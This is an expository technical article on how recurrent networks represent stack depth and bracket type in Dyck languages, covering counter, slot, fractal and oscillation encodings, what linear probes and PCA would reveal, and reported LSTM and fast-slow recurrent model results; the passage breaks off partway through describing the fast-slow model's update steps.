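# How recurrent networks represent stack depth and bracket type in Dyck languages, and what energy and PCA analyses of their hidden states show

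## Dyck languages, stacks and recurrent networks

A Dyck language, named after the mathematician Walther von Dyck, is a set of bracket strings in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket and the pairs nest correctly. The string `([{}])` belongs to such a language, but `([)]` does not, because the round bracket closes while the square bracket inside it is still open. Researchers test neural networks on these languages because they isolate nesting, which also occurs in arithmetic, program code and English clauses. Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, gives the formal reason for the choice. By a theorem of Chomsky and Schützenberger, one can build any context-free language (roughly, any language whose grammar allows unlimited nesting) from a Dyck language by filtering its strings with a finite-state rule and then replacing symbols.

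A recurrent neural network reads a string one token at a time and carries only a fixed-size vector, its hidden state, from each token to the next. After training on bracket strings, such a network can often supply the right closing bracket at each point, so its hidden state must hold some record of which brackets are still open. How does the hidden state represent the number of open brackets and their types?

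### Depth, stack top and stack contents

The simplest case, Dyck-1, has one type of bracket. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) defines it by two conditions: no prefix of the string contains more closing than opening brackets, and the whole string contains equal numbers of each. The string `())(()` meets the second condition but fails the first at its third token.

Dyck-k has k types of bracket, and each closing bracket must match the type of its opening bracket. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, write it as a grammar with one symbol, X. X becomes either the empty string or an opening bracket of some type, another X, a closing bracket of the same type, and a further X. They define depth at position t as the number of opening brackets minus closing brackets up to t. Dyck-(k,m) is the set of Dyck-k strings whose depth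 never exceeds m. They limit depth because clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep in natural language.

A program that checks such strings would use a stack, a list that changes only at one end. Each opening bracket goes onto the end of the list (a push), and each closing bracket removes the last entry (a pop). For `([{}])` the steps are these, with the stack written from its oldest entry to its newest:

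| Token read | Depth | Stack top | Stack contents | Legal closing bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0 | none | empty | none |
| `(` | 1 | `(` | `(` | `)` |
| `[` | 2 | `[` | `([` | `]` |
| `{` | 3 | `{` | `([{` | `}` |
| `}` | 2 | `[` | `([` | `]` |
| `]` | 1 | `(` | `(` | `)` |
| `)` | 0 | none | empty | none |

Later claims about trained networks concern three columns of this table. Depth is the number of open brackets. The stack top is the most recent bracket that is still open, and its type alone determines which closing bracket is legal. The stack contents are the full ordered list of open brackets, which determines both the depth and the top. Many lists can share the same depth and top. For example, `([{` and `[({` both have depth 3 with `{` on top. The rows after `[` and after `}` also match in every column, although different tokens came before them. The same continuations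 are legal at both points, so a network could return to the same hidden state without losing any information it needs.

The gap between these variables depends on k and m. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues, 2026) used Dyck-(30,5), which has k = 30 bracket types and allows at most m = 5 open brackets. At depth d there are k^d possible stacks, since each of the d entries can have any of k types. The total number of stacks is the sum of k^d for d from 0 to m, which here is 1 + 30 + 900 + 27,000 + 810,000 + 24,300,000. The last column below gives the base-2 logarithm of each count, which is the number of bits needed to give every value its own code.

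| Variable | Possible values | In Dyck-(30,5) | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | m + 1 | 6 | 2.6 |
| Stack top, or none | k + 1 | 31 | 5.0 |
| Depth and stack top together | mk + 1 | 151 | 7.2 |
| Stack contents | sum of k^d, d = 0 to m | 25,137,931 | 24.6 |

Hewitt and colleagues put the count more loosely at about k^(m+1), which would be 729 million here, but their figure of over 34 billion for k = 128 and m = 5 agrees with the sum. A measurement that recovered both depth and stack top without error would supply 7.2 of the 24.6 bits. At depth 5, each result would still be consistent with 810,000 different stacks.

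A network needs the remaining bits, even though the next closing bracket depends only on the top of the stack. Hewitt and colleagues prove this by supposing that two different sequences of m openings lead to the same hidden state. The closings that complete the first sequence are illegal after the second, but the network makes the same predictions from the same state, so it must be wrong on one of them. A network that handles every string in Dyck-(k,m) therefore has a different hidden state for every full stack. Its hidden state must carry information about the stack's contents, but the proof leaves open how the state encodes them.

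### Counters and stacks

With one bracket type, all stack entries are identical, so the stack holds no information except its depth. A counter that goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket can therefore replace it.

Two counters, one for round brackets and one for square, are not enough for Dyck-2 because they don't record the order in which the brackets were opened. Both counters read 1 after either `([` or `[(`, but the only legal closing bracket is `]` in the first case and `)` in the second. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) contrasts Dyck-2 with Shuffle-2, in which each bracket type must balance by itself but may cross the other freely. Shuffle-2 permits either closing bracket after `([`, which can be determined from the two counters alone.

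Adding more counters does not solve this problem. Merrill explains that the number of configurations a fixed set of counters can reach grows only polynomially with input length, whereas Dyck-k with two or more bracket types requires exponentially many. Twenty opening brackets of two types can come in 1,048,576 orders, all of which a stack can distinguish, but the pair of counters just described can end in only 21 combinations. This argument applies to counters that step by one, reset and test for zero. If a machine can also multiply and divide a number, that number can encode an entire stack, given enough digits. One would therefore expect a clear signal of depth in a trained network's hidden state whether the network used a counter or a stack.

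### How a recurrent network carries its state

A recurrent network applies one learned function f at every token:

`h_t = f(h_(t-1), x_t)`

Here x_t is a vector representing the current token, h_(t-1) is the hidden state after the previous token, and h_t is the new hidden state. In the simplest version, f multiplies both inputs by learned matrices, adds a constant vector and squashes each number in the result into a fixed range. Another learned layer turns the hidden state into scores for the possible predictions. Earlier tokens can affect later predictions only through h.

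The long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries a second vector, the cell state. Learned gates with values between 0 and 1 control how much of the cell state the network erases, how much new input it writes and how much it passes on for prediction. Unlike both networks, the fast-slow recurrent model (FSRM) of Takashiro and colleagues applies its update several times per token.

A transformer does not have to compress the past in this way, because its attention layers can use the representations of all earlier tokens. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) built a two-layer transformer by hand for Dyck languages with k bracket types and a maximum depth of m. The first layer attends to all previous tokens to count the depth, and the second uses the depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket. The memory needed per token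 grows with log k, whereas a recurrent network needs memory proportional to m log k, but the transformer's numbers need more digits as the input gets longer. According to *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024), a one-layer transformer that recognizes Dyck-2 with bounded depth must have a width that grows linearly with the length of the input.

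The depth bound m makes the task possible for a fixed-size hidden state. If a state has n numbers of p bits each, the network has at most 2^(np) distinct states, however long it runs. Unlimited depth would require it to distinguish infinitely many stacks. With a bound, the number of possible stacks is finite, so the language can be written as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. Hewitt and colleagues do this with one state per stack, plus one for acceptance and one for rejection. An empty stack allows any opening bracket or the end of the string, a partly filled one allows any opening bracket or the matching closing bracket, and a full one allows only the matching closing bracket. These rules do not depend on the string's length. *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (Bhattamishra,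 Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) gives a hand-built network whose required numerical precision rises with stack depth, so fixed precision suffices for strings of any length if depth is bounded. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) places bounded-depth Dyck recognition among the star-free languages, a subclass of the finite-state languages that involves no periodic counting.

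In principle, a network could therefore solve Dyck-(30,5) with a table of some 25 million unrelated states and nothing that resembles pushing or popping. The training data make this unlikely. Takashiro and colleagues trained on 10,000 strings of at most 40 tokens, or at most 400,000 positions, so the training set covered no more than 1.6 percent of the possible stack contents. A network that succeeds on the rest must exploit something that different stack contents have in common, which could be a stack in the programmer's sense but need not be.

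### The closing-bracket prediction task

*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) distinguishes three objectives used to train networks on formal languages. In recognition, the network reads a whole string and classifies it as inside or outside the language, so training requires examples of both. In language modeling, it assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. In next-symbol prediction, it marks each symbol as allowed or not allowed at the next position.

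Next-token accuracy is a poor measure for Dyck languages. Wherever the depth is below the limit m, the next token may be an opening bracket of any type, and if the generator picks the type at random, no network can predict it better than chance. Hewitt and colleagues note that a counter is enough for the other decisions, such as whether the string may end or whether the stack is full. Only the type of a closing bracket tests memory for nested order. They therefore trained ordinary language models but scored only the closing brackets. They divided the probability of the correct closing bracket by the total probability of all closing brackets, and counted a prediction as confident if the result was above 0.8.

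Takashiro and colleagues built the same idea into the target. At every position, the network has to output the closing bracket for the most recent unclosed bracket, or `*` if the stack is empty, regardless of which token comes next. Each position therefore has one right answer. After `({[]`, for example, the target is `}`. The last column of the first table lists the targets for its string, ending with `*`.

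A network that had lost the entire stack could still score about 50 percent, the chance rate that Takashiro and colleagues give, because half the tokens in a balanced string are opening brackets and the target right after an opening bracket is simply its partner. Their token-by-token percentages are also not comparable with those of Suzgun and colleagues or Bhattamishra and colleagues, who ask for the full set of legal next symbols and count a string as correct only if every position in it is correct. If errors were independent, a network with 99 percent accuracy per token would get through only about 37 percent of 100-token strings without a mistake.

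### Longer strings and deeper strings

A network may fail on a long string because it has lost track of a familiar stack, or because the string contains a stack deeper than any in training. Longer strings with the same depth bound test whether the network can keep track of the same set of stacks over more steps without its representation drifting. Raising the depth bound also requires the network to apply its updates to states it never had to form in training, which is closer to testing for a general stack procedure.

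Without a cap on depth, longer random strings also tend to nest deeper. Even with a cap of m, a generator that opens and closes brackets with equal probability takes on the order of m² steps to go from an empty stack to a full one. Hewitt and colleagues therefore trained on strings of up to 84 tokens for m = 3 and up to 180 for m = 5, so that the longest strings could fill and empty the stack about three times.

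An experiment by Bhattamishra and colleagues shows the effect of mixing length and depth. They trained LSTMs on Dyck-2 strings of 2 to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of 52 to 100 tokens. The LSTMs got 75.1 percent of the test strings right when depth was unrestricted, and 99.6 percent when depth was capped at 10 in both training and testing. Much of the apparent failure on longer strings was therefore due to their greater depth. Takashiro and colleagues also tested length and depth separately, using Dyck languages with 30 bracket types. One test used strings of up to 2,560 tokens and kept the maximum depth at 5, as in training. The other kept the training lengths but raised the maximum depth to 10, which increases the number of possible stacks to about 611 trillion.

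A model that handles long expressions may still fail on deeply nested ones. Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, trained a neural cellular automaton to judge arithmetic expressions of up to 12 tokens. This model is a grid of cells that all apply the same learned local rule at once, and it is not recurrent over tokens. It made no errors at 1,000 tokens, where the legal test expressions were flat, but failed on purely nested expressions only two levels deep. When Wei added more nested examples to the training data, the same architecture reached depth 10 but became less accurate on long expressions. A small transformer showed the same trade-off.

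## Ways a fixed-size hidden state can encode a stack

To predict closing brackets, a network needs a hidden state that an opening bracket changes and the matching closing bracket restores, at least in the respects that affect later predictions. Researchers designed some encodings with this property by hand to prove what recurrent networks can compute, and found others in small trained networks.

Two networks that make identical predictions but encode the stack differently can give opposite results under two common analyses, linear probing and principal component analysis (PCA). A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on frozen hidden states to predict a variable such as depth. PCA projects the states onto the directions in which they vary most.

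### Counters

A counter holds only the depth, so one unit is enough. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, prove that this works for Dyck-1 in state space models, which are recurrent networks with a particularly simple update:

`h_t = A(x_t) ∘ h_(t-1) + B(x_t)`

The symbol ∘ means that each unit has its own multiplier, or gate. For a counter, the gate A is always 1 and the increment B is +1 or −1, depending on the bracket. The count can grow without limit, so the proof assumes that the network can store arbitrarily large numbers.

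Units that squash their values into a fixed range can represent depth as a fraction instead. *Fractal Encoding of Context Free Grammars in Connectionist Networks* (Tabor, 2000) describes a device by Jordan Pollack whose memory unit starts at 1, halves at each opening bracket and doubles at each closing bracket, so at depth d it holds 1/2^d.

Both counters would show up in PCA as a single component ordered by depth. The first spaces the depths evenly, so a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of units, recovers depth exactly. In the halving counter, depths 0 and 1 are 0.5 apart but depths 4 and 5 are only 0.03 apart, so a straight line fitted to depths 0 to 5, each equally common, would explain only 82 percent of the variance in depth. The unit still determines depth perfectly, and a classifier with a threshold between each pair of neighbouring values would make no errors.

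Neither counter records bracket types, but counting can do slightly more than this. Rodriguez and Wiles (1997), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, trained a network on a simple palindrome language, where the second half of each string mirrors the first. The network kept counts that depended on the symbol and could also copy and store them.

### Slots

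Hewitt and colleagues give each open bracket its own block of units, which they call a stack slot. In the simplest version, a slot has k units, one for each bracket type. A filled slot has a 1 in the unit for its bracket's type and 0 elsewhere, and an empty slot is all zeros. Slot 1 holds the top of the stack. A push moves every entry down one slot and writes the new type into slot 1, and a pop moves every entry back up.

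Multiplying the hidden state by a suitable matrix performs either shift. The difficulty is that a simple recurrent network has only one recurrent matrix, W, and applies it whichever bracket arrives. Hewitt and colleagues get round this by making room for two copies of the stack, a push copy and a pop copy, one of which is always empty. At each token the network does the following:

1. W adds the two copies together. One of them is all zeros, so the sum is the current stack.
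2. W also shifts this stack in both directions, sending the downward shift to the push copy and the upward shift to the pop copy.
3. The input term adds a large negative number to every unit of the copy that does not fit the current bracket. For an opening bracket, it also writes the new type into slot 1 of the push copy.
4. The squashing function turns large positive totals into 1 and large negative totals into 0, which leaves one clean copy and blanks the other.

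Suppose the squashing function outputs exactly 1 for inputs of β or more and exactly 0 for inputs of −β or less. The weights are set so that a unit in the surviving copy receives β if it should be 1 and −β if it should be 0. A unit in the other copy receives −β or −3β, so it becomes 0. Because every value is exactly 0 or 1 after each step, errors do not build up over long strings.

Here is the construction at work with two bracket types and three slots, where 10 stands for `(` and 01 for `[`:

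| Token read | Stack contents | Push copy, slots 1 to 3 | Pop copy, slots 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | 10 00 00 | 00 00 00 |
| `[` | `([` | 01 10 00 | 00 00 00 |
| `(` | `([(` | 10 01 10 | 00 00 00 |
| `)` | `([` | 00 00 00 | 01 10 00 |

The second and last rows have the same stack, `([`, but their hidden states share no active units. A network can therefore implement a stack exactly and still have different hidden states for the same stack.

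This version takes 2mk units, or 300 for Dyck-(30,5). A more compact version writes each type as a binary number of ⌈log k⌉ bits (log base 2, rounded up), which is 5 bits for thirty types. The 1s in one binary code can include all the 1s in another, so an output layer that only checked for matching 1s could mistake one type for another. Hewitt and colleagues therefore add the complement of each bit, along with ⌈log k⌉ − 1 units that are always 1 in a filled slot, and adjust the output scores. Each slot then has 3⌈log k⌉ − 1 units, which is 14 here. Two copies of m slots take 6m⌈log k⌉ − 2m units, or 140 for Dyck-(30,5). The best earlier construction that Hewitt and colleagues know of treats the language as an arbitrary finite automaton and needs on the order of k^(m/2) units, roughly 4,900 here before constant factors.

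No recurrent network can do much better. Each of the k^m full stacks needs its own hidden state, so a network needs at least (m log k)/p units if each unit holds p bits, or at least 25 one-bit units for Dyck-(30,5). *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (Svete, Chan and Cotterell, 2024) gets closer to this limit by showing that the complements are unnecessary, which leaves 2m⌈log(k+1)⌉ units, or 50 for Dyck-(30,5). This is twice the minimum because one of the two copies is always empty.

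Slots make every stack entry equally easy for a linear probe to read. In the 140-unit version, each filled slot contains exactly nine 1s whatever its type, so the sum of all units is nine times the depth. Which copy is in use affects the hidden state more than any single bracket type does, so the first principal component would mainly separate states that follow an opening bracket from states that follow a closing one. Depth would come next, with the bracket types spread over many weaker directions. In the 50-unit version, the number of 1s varies with the type, so the sum no longer gives the depth, but a threshold on each slot still shows whether it is empty.

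Hewitt and colleagues also build a stack in an LSTM, using 3m⌈log k⌉ − m units (70 for Dyck-(30,5)). Entries stay in place, with the oldest in slot 1. A push opens the input gate only at the first free slot, and a pop uses the forget gate to clear the last filled one. The cell state holds the whole stack, but the output gate passes only the top entry to the vector used for prediction. A probe trained on that vector would find the top entry and the depth but none of the deeper entries, which a probe could read from the cell state. The analyst's numbering of the entries also matters, because an entry's slot depends on its distance from the bottom of the stack in the LSTM and from the top in the simple network.

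Slots can also store brackets by depth without working as a stack. Sarrof and colleagues describe a two-layer state space model whose first layer counts depth and whose second layer stores the last bracket opened at each depth. Each value stays until another overwrites it, so a closing bracket can lower the count without erasing anything. After `([{}` the depth is 2, but the entry for depth 3 can still be `{`. This design and Hewitt and colleagues' stack make the same predictions, and in both the number of units grows with m log k. A probe would find the depth and the type of every open bracket in either network. Finding the type of a bracket that had already closed would be evidence for Sarrof and colleagues' design.

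Svete and colleagues use the same shifting slots for n-gram models, which predict each symbol from the n − 1 symbols before it. Each new symbol pushes the others down one slot and the oldest is lost, so the memory does not track nesting. To identify a stack, one would therefore have to find recent brackets in separate slots and also see a closing bracket move the older entries back up.

### A stack in one number

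Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, fit an entire stack into one number between 0 and 1. They use it to prove that a finite recurrent network with unlimited precision can simulate any Turing machine. Take two bracket types, with a = 0 for `(` and a = 1 for `[`, and let the empty stack be s = 0. The two operations are:

`push: s → s/4 + (2a + 1)/4`

`pop: s → 4s − (2a + 1)`

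Reading `(` gives 0.25. Reading `[` next gives 0.0625 + 0.75 = 0.8125. The closing bracket `]` then gives 4 × 0.8125 − 3 = 0.25, the value for `(` alone. The number 0.8125 is 0.31 in base 4, where the digit 3 stands for the `[` on top and the digit 1 for the `(` below it. A push moves all the digits one place to the right, and a pop moves them back.

The value s lies from 0.25 up to 0.5 when `(` is on top of the stack, and from 0.75 up to 1 when `[` is on top. The network can read the top by computing 4s − 2 and clipping the result to the range from 0 to 1, which gives 0 for `(` and 1 for `[`. Clipping 4s in the same way gives 0 only if the stack is empty. Ordinary binary digits would not work, because binary numbers that begin 0.0111... can be arbitrarily close to binary 0.1, which leaves no gap for a threshold.

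A linear probe on s could read the top but little else:

| Stack contents | s |
|---|---|
| `(` | 0.2500 |
| `((` | 0.3125 |
| `[(` | 0.4375 |
| `[` | 0.7500 |
| `([` | 0.8125 |
| `[[` | 0.9375 |

Stacks of depth 1 and depth 2 are interleaved, so no threshold separates them. Among the four stacks of depth 2, the type of the lower bracket alternates from one value to the next. The network can still recover the whole stack by popping. If a probe failed here, the cause would be the probe's limits, because the hidden state stores the complete stack.

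Precision limits how deep a stack the code can store. Two stacks of depth d that differ only in their oldest bracket are 2/4^d apart, which is about 0.002 at depth 5 and 0.000002 at depth 10. A single-precision number, with 24 significant bits, can hold every stack exactly up to depth 12, and a double-precision number, with 53, can do so up to depth 26. Beyond that, rounding destroys the oldest entries first. Each pop also multiplies any error in s by 4, so nine pops magnify noise 262,144 times.

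More bracket types bring the encodings closer together. The natural extension to 30 types uses base 60, and the encodings of depth-5 stacks can be as little as 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ apart. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a single-precision number could not encode all the stacks of Dyck-(30,5) this way.

Tabor uses one coordinate for each bracket type, so adding types does not require more precision per coordinate. All coordinates start at 1/2. Pushing type n halves every coordinate and adds 1/2 to the nth, and popping it doubles every coordinate and subtracts 1 from the nth. With two types, the state starts at (0.5, 0.5), moves to (0.75, 0.25) after `(` and to (0.375, 0.625) after `[`, and returns to (0.75, 0.25) after `]`. The top of the stack is the type whose coordinate exceeds 1/2. The possible states form a fractal, a shape that contains smaller copies of itself.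 It has one branch for each type that can be on top of the stack, and each branch contains a smaller branch for each type that can be just below, and so on. Tabor proves that machines built on such codes recognize exactly the same languages as machines with an ordinary unlimited stack. The required precision still grows with depth, as it must when any code represents unlimited nesting in a bounded space, but a depth of 5 needs only six binary places per coordinate.

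Whether depth is visible in this code depends on the coordinates' starting value, which has no effect on behaviour. Each push halves the sum of the coordinates and adds 1/2, so if every coordinate starts at 1/2, the sum at depth d with k types is 1 + (k/2 − 1)/2^d. For 30 types, it falls from 15 at depth 0 to 8, 4.5 and 2.75 at the next three depths. A probe could therefore read depth by placing thresholds on the sum, and depth would dominate the first principal component. For two types, the sum is always 1. It is also always 1 for 30 types if every coordinate starts at 1/30. Pushing and popping work just as well, but no linear fit can recover depth if all the types are equally common, and PCA would show only differences between types.

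Tabor sees a resemblance between this code and the simple recurrent network that Jeffrey Elman trained on sentences with embedded clauses in 1991. Different classes of word occupied different regions of the network's hidden space, and phrases of the same kind produced similar paths through it, displaced slightly for each level of embedding. Similarly, in a fractal code, the top of the stack determines the large-scale position, and deeper entries adjust it by smaller and smaller amounts.

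### Trajectories around fixed points

In the 1990s, networks trained on nested strings learned to count in ways nobody had designed. The standard task was the language a^n b^n, n copies of a followed by n copies of b, like n opening brackets followed by n closing ones. Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, found a network that was trained on values of n up to 11 and still worked up to n = 18, according to Tabor's summary.

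Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, worked out how such networks count. They treated the network as two functions of the hidden state, F_a for reading an a and F_b for reading a b. Each function has a fixed point, a state that it leaves unchanged. Near a fixed point, each step multiplies the state's distance from it along certain directions by a roughly constant factor, called an eigenvalue. The state moves closer to the fixed point if the eigenvalue's absolute value is below 1 and farther away if it is above 1. If the eigenvalue is negative, the state also switches to the other side of the fixed point at every step.

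Each a brings the state closer to the fixed point of F_a, so the remaining distance encodes the count. The first b moves the state near the fixed point of F_b, which attracts along one axis and repels along another. Each further b pushes the state away along the repelling axis until it crosses a boundary, past which the network predicts the start of a new string. For the numbers of a's and b's to match, the expansion under F_b must undo the contraction under F_a, and the two fixed points must line up so that the jump between them preserves the count. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, contrast this use of transient motion with networks that represent each state of a finite automaton as a region of hidden space.

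Bodén and Blair (2003), in *Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses*, measured these conditions in a larger collection of about 1,200 networks, each with two state units, trained on a^n b^n with n from 1 to 10. In these networks the input multiplies the previous state, so F_a and F_b can have largely separate weights. About 150 networks learned the task. In about 5 percent of these, the state moved steadily in one direction for a and back for b, which worked poorly on longer strings. The others used one of two methods.

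About 80 percent of the successful networks used damped oscillation, the method that Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman had analysed. In a sample of 60, the largest eigenvalue averaged −0.68 for F_a and −1.42 for F_b, and their product averaged 0.96, close to the 1 that exact cancellation requires. The state alternates sides of the fixed point as it approaches, so a linear probe recovers depth poorly. With an eigenvalue of −0.68, the position along the main axis at depths 0 to 5 is proportional to 1, −0.68, 0.46, −0.31, 0.21 and −0.15. A straight line fitted to these values would explain only 12 percent of the variance in depth, although the distance from the fixed point determines depth completely.

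Another 15 percent or so used what Bodén and Blair call entangled spiralling, in which the fixed points of F_a and F_b nearly coincide. Each a rotates the state around them and usually draws it slightly inward, and each b rotates it back and pushes it outward. The average eigenvalues correspond to a turn of about 60 degrees per symbol, so after six a's the state has turned almost a full circle and differs mainly in its distance from the centre. Near the fixed points, the average contraction of 0.97 and expansion of 1.27 do not cancel, so an accurate count must depend partly on the nonlinearity of F_a and F_b further out. PCA would show a spiral across two components, neither of which alone represents depth.

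The two methods also differ in whether they represent equal depths with the same state. Bodén and Blair tested this with balanced strings of one bracket type, where an opening bracket can follow a closing one. In a spiralling network, the state after `((` is nearly the same as after `(((())`, since both have depth 2. An oscillating network uses separate regions for opening and closing, so the state after `(((` differs from the state after `((((())`, although both have depth 3. It can still process mixed strings if the axes of F_a and F_b line up in both directions, so that the network keeps the count whenever it switches regions.

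The spiralling networks did worse than the oscillating ones, although the spiral looks better suited to balanced strings. After further training, ten networks of each kind processed 100 random balanced strings. The oscillating networks averaged 78 correct and the spiralling ones 52. On a^n b^n, the oscillating networks reached n = 18.9 on average and the spiralling ones 12.6. All of the networks that learned balanced strings had learned a^n b^n first. None of 300 networks that started from random weights succeeded.

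A small mismatch between contraction and expansion can cause no errors on short strings. Tabor derives that, after n openings, such a machine predicts a number of closings equal to n times a constant, rounded up to a whole number. If the constant is 0.99 instead of 1, the machine is right for every n up to 99 and first stops one bracket short at n = 100. A network can therefore perform perfectly on all its training lengths without learning exact inverse operations.

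These networks had to track only one bracket type, so they show how training can produce a counter, which can do less than a stack. There is also some evidence from tasks that require more than counting. *Fractal Analysis Illuminates the Form of Connectionist Structural Gradualness* (2013) examines networks trained on mirror-image strings, where the number of possible sequences to remember grows exponentially with depth, as it does with several bracket types. It builds on earlier findings that networks trained on such unbounded languages tend to form fractal codes.

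### What each encoding would look like

PCA depends more on the choice of coordinates than probes do. If every hidden state is multiplied by the same invertible matrix, anything that could be recovered with a weighted sum can still be recovered with new weights. The principal components can change completely, because the matrix may stretch some directions and shrink others. Nothing in particular makes a trained network line up its slots with individual units or give depth a large share of the variance. The PCA column below therefore applies only to the encodings as their designers wrote them or, for the last two rows, as Bodén and Blair found them. "By thresholds" means that cut-offs on a weighted sum of units separate the values, although a straight line does not fit them exactly.

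| Encoding | Is depth linearly readable? | Are deeper entries linearly readable? | Leading principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter, ±1 | Yes | None stored | Depth, evenly spaced |
| Counter, halving and doubling | By thresholds | None stored | Depth, increasingly crowded |
| Slots in a simple network (140 units) | Yes | Yes, by position from the top | Opening or closing bracket last, then depth |
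| Slots in an LSTM (70 units) | Yes | Yes in the cell state, by position from the bottom; no in the output vector | Depth, in the cell state |
| Depth count plus last bracket at each depth | Yes | Yes, possibly with closed brackets too | Depth, if the count has a wide range |
| Fractal code in one number | No | No | Type of the stack top |
| Fractal code with one coordinate per type | By thresholds or not at all, depending on the starting point | No | Depth or bracket types, depending on the starting point |
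| Damped oscillation | Poorly | None stored | Alternating sides, and opening or closing phase |
| Entangled spiral | Poorly | None stored | A spiral across two components |

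## How well trained recurrent networks track brackets

LSTMs almost always learn to count one type of bracket. With two or more types, their scores depend on the training procedure, how deeply the test strings nest, and which predictions the researchers score. The FSRM handles far longer strings than an LSTM can, but the strings in its main test require only the top two entries of a stack.

### LSTMs on one and several bracket types

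Suzgun and colleagues trained small LSTMs on 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 tokens and tested them on 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 tokens. They ran each experiment ten times. On Dyck-1, nine of the ten LSTMs got every longer string right, and the other got 99.98 percent right. These networks had three units, but a single unit acting as a counter was enough.

The same method failed on Dyck-2. The best of ten LSTMs, each with four units, got 48.24 percent of new strings right at the training lengths and 1.46 percent at the longer lengths. Suzgun and colleagues also trained LSTMs on strings from the same Dyck-2 generator but set the targets by the rules of Shuffle-2, which lets the two bracket types cross. All ten of these LSTMs got at least 96.84 percent of the longer strings right. The strings were equally long and deep in both experiments, so the difficulty was remembering the order of the bracket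 types.

The best Dyck-2 network also got only 52 percent of its training strings right, so it had failed to fit even the training data. Bhattamishra and colleagues dispute that LSTMs generally fail in this way. They tried about 56 combinations of settings, and the five best averaged 99.5 percent on new strings of the same lengths as the training strings. They report that LSTMs also succeeded within the size limits of the earlier study, for example with eight units, and suggest that more thorough tuning explains the difference in results.

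Sennhauser and Berwick (2018), in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, gave LSTMs an easier task. The next bracket was always a closing one, and the network only had to choose which of two types it was, so guessing would be right half the time. They generated a million strings of 100 brackets and trained on half of them. An LSTM with 50 units chose the wrong type 0.38 percent of the time.

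They then left some depths out of training, measuring depth as the deepest nesting reached between a closing bracket and its partner. Networks with 10 units trained only on odd depths made 5.9 times as many errors, on average, when the test included even depths. When the training strings included only depths below 13, the networks did much worse on deeper strings or did not generalize at all. The greatest depth that an LSTM could handle with 5 percent error grew only as the logarithm of its number of units. The slot encodings described earlier need units only in proportion to depth, so these LSTMs used their units very inefficiently.

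Sennhauser and Berwick conclude that LSTMs learn a statistical approximation rather than the rules of the language. The failure at depths greater than those in training is stronger evidence for this than the errors at depths skipped in training, since a sixfold increase from a 1 percent error rate would still leave 94 percent of brackets right. Hewitt and colleagues raise a narrower possibility, that a network learns which strings lead to the same stack but cannot handle stacks absent from training.

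*Can Recurrent Neural Networks Learn Nested Recursion?* (Bernardy, 2018) tested longer strings and deeper nesting separately, using five bracket types. The training strings had 10 brackets, so their depth could not exceed 5. On strings of 18 brackets nested no deeper than the training strings, an LSTM with 40 units predicted at least 88 percent of closing brackets correctly at every position. Bernardy then wrapped 10-bracket strings in five more pairs. Accuracy fell to about 60 percent at the worst position, then rose to nearly 90 percent at the end of the string, where guessing would give about 20 percent. Bernardy kept the version of each network that scored best on the test data, so these figures are somewhat inflated.

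The recovery at the end is odd, because the last closing bracket has to match the opening bracket that is farthest away. Bernardy's explanation is that the LSTM counted brackets to find the end of the string and separately stored the first bracket. This method requires a counter and one stored bracket type but no stack. Suzgun and colleagues found something similar when they trained a four-unit LSTM to predict only the last closing bracket of each Dyck-2 string. The network learned this task perfectly, and its cell state appeared to perform some complex form of counting. Bernardy also tested a network with a stack built into its state, and it made no errors on the deeper strings.

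Bhattamishra and colleagues found that capping the depth at 10 helped more when there were more bracket types. On Dyck-4 strings of 52 to 100 tokens, LSTMs scored 50.7 percent with unrestricted depth and 95.1 percent with the cap. On capped strings of 102 to 150 tokens, they scored 87.0 percent. In a separate experiment, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained on depths up to 15 and tested on depths 16 to 20, keeping the range of lengths the same. Accuracy fell gradually with each added level.

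The usual way of training networks may partly explain these failures. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) replaced gradient descent with an evolutionary search for the network that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the network and to encode the training data using its predictions. From 500 training strings, the search found a Dyck-1 network that they proved correct for strings of any length. For Dyck-2, where they give no proof, they used 20,000 training strings and counted a step as correct if the network gave every illegal symbol a probability below 0.005. Their network met this standard at 99.3 percent of steps, and the best conventional network at 89.0 percent.

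### The fast-slow recurrent model

An LSTM updates its state once per token. The FSRM updates its state T times per token with the same weights each time, and Takashiro and colleagues set T to 5 for the bracket task. Let s number the tokens in a string and let t number the inner updates made for one token. If C_s is a vector encoding token s, and Z_s(t) is the hidden state after t inner updates, then:

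`Z_s(t+1) = R(Z_s(t), C_s), for t = 0, ..., T − 1`

`Z_(s+1)(0) = Z_s(T)`

The function R is a learned update based on AKOrN, in which unit vectors rotate and pull one another into alignment. The second equation makes the final state for one token the starting state for the next. The state begins as random numbers, and nothing resets it until the string ends. C_s stays the same during the five updates, so they give the network more computation for combining the token with what it has stored, but no new information about the string.

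For brackets, Takashiro and colleagues used two such layers. Each token triggers the following steps:

1. Layer 1 starts from the state it reached on the previous token. It updates this state five times, reading C_s each time.
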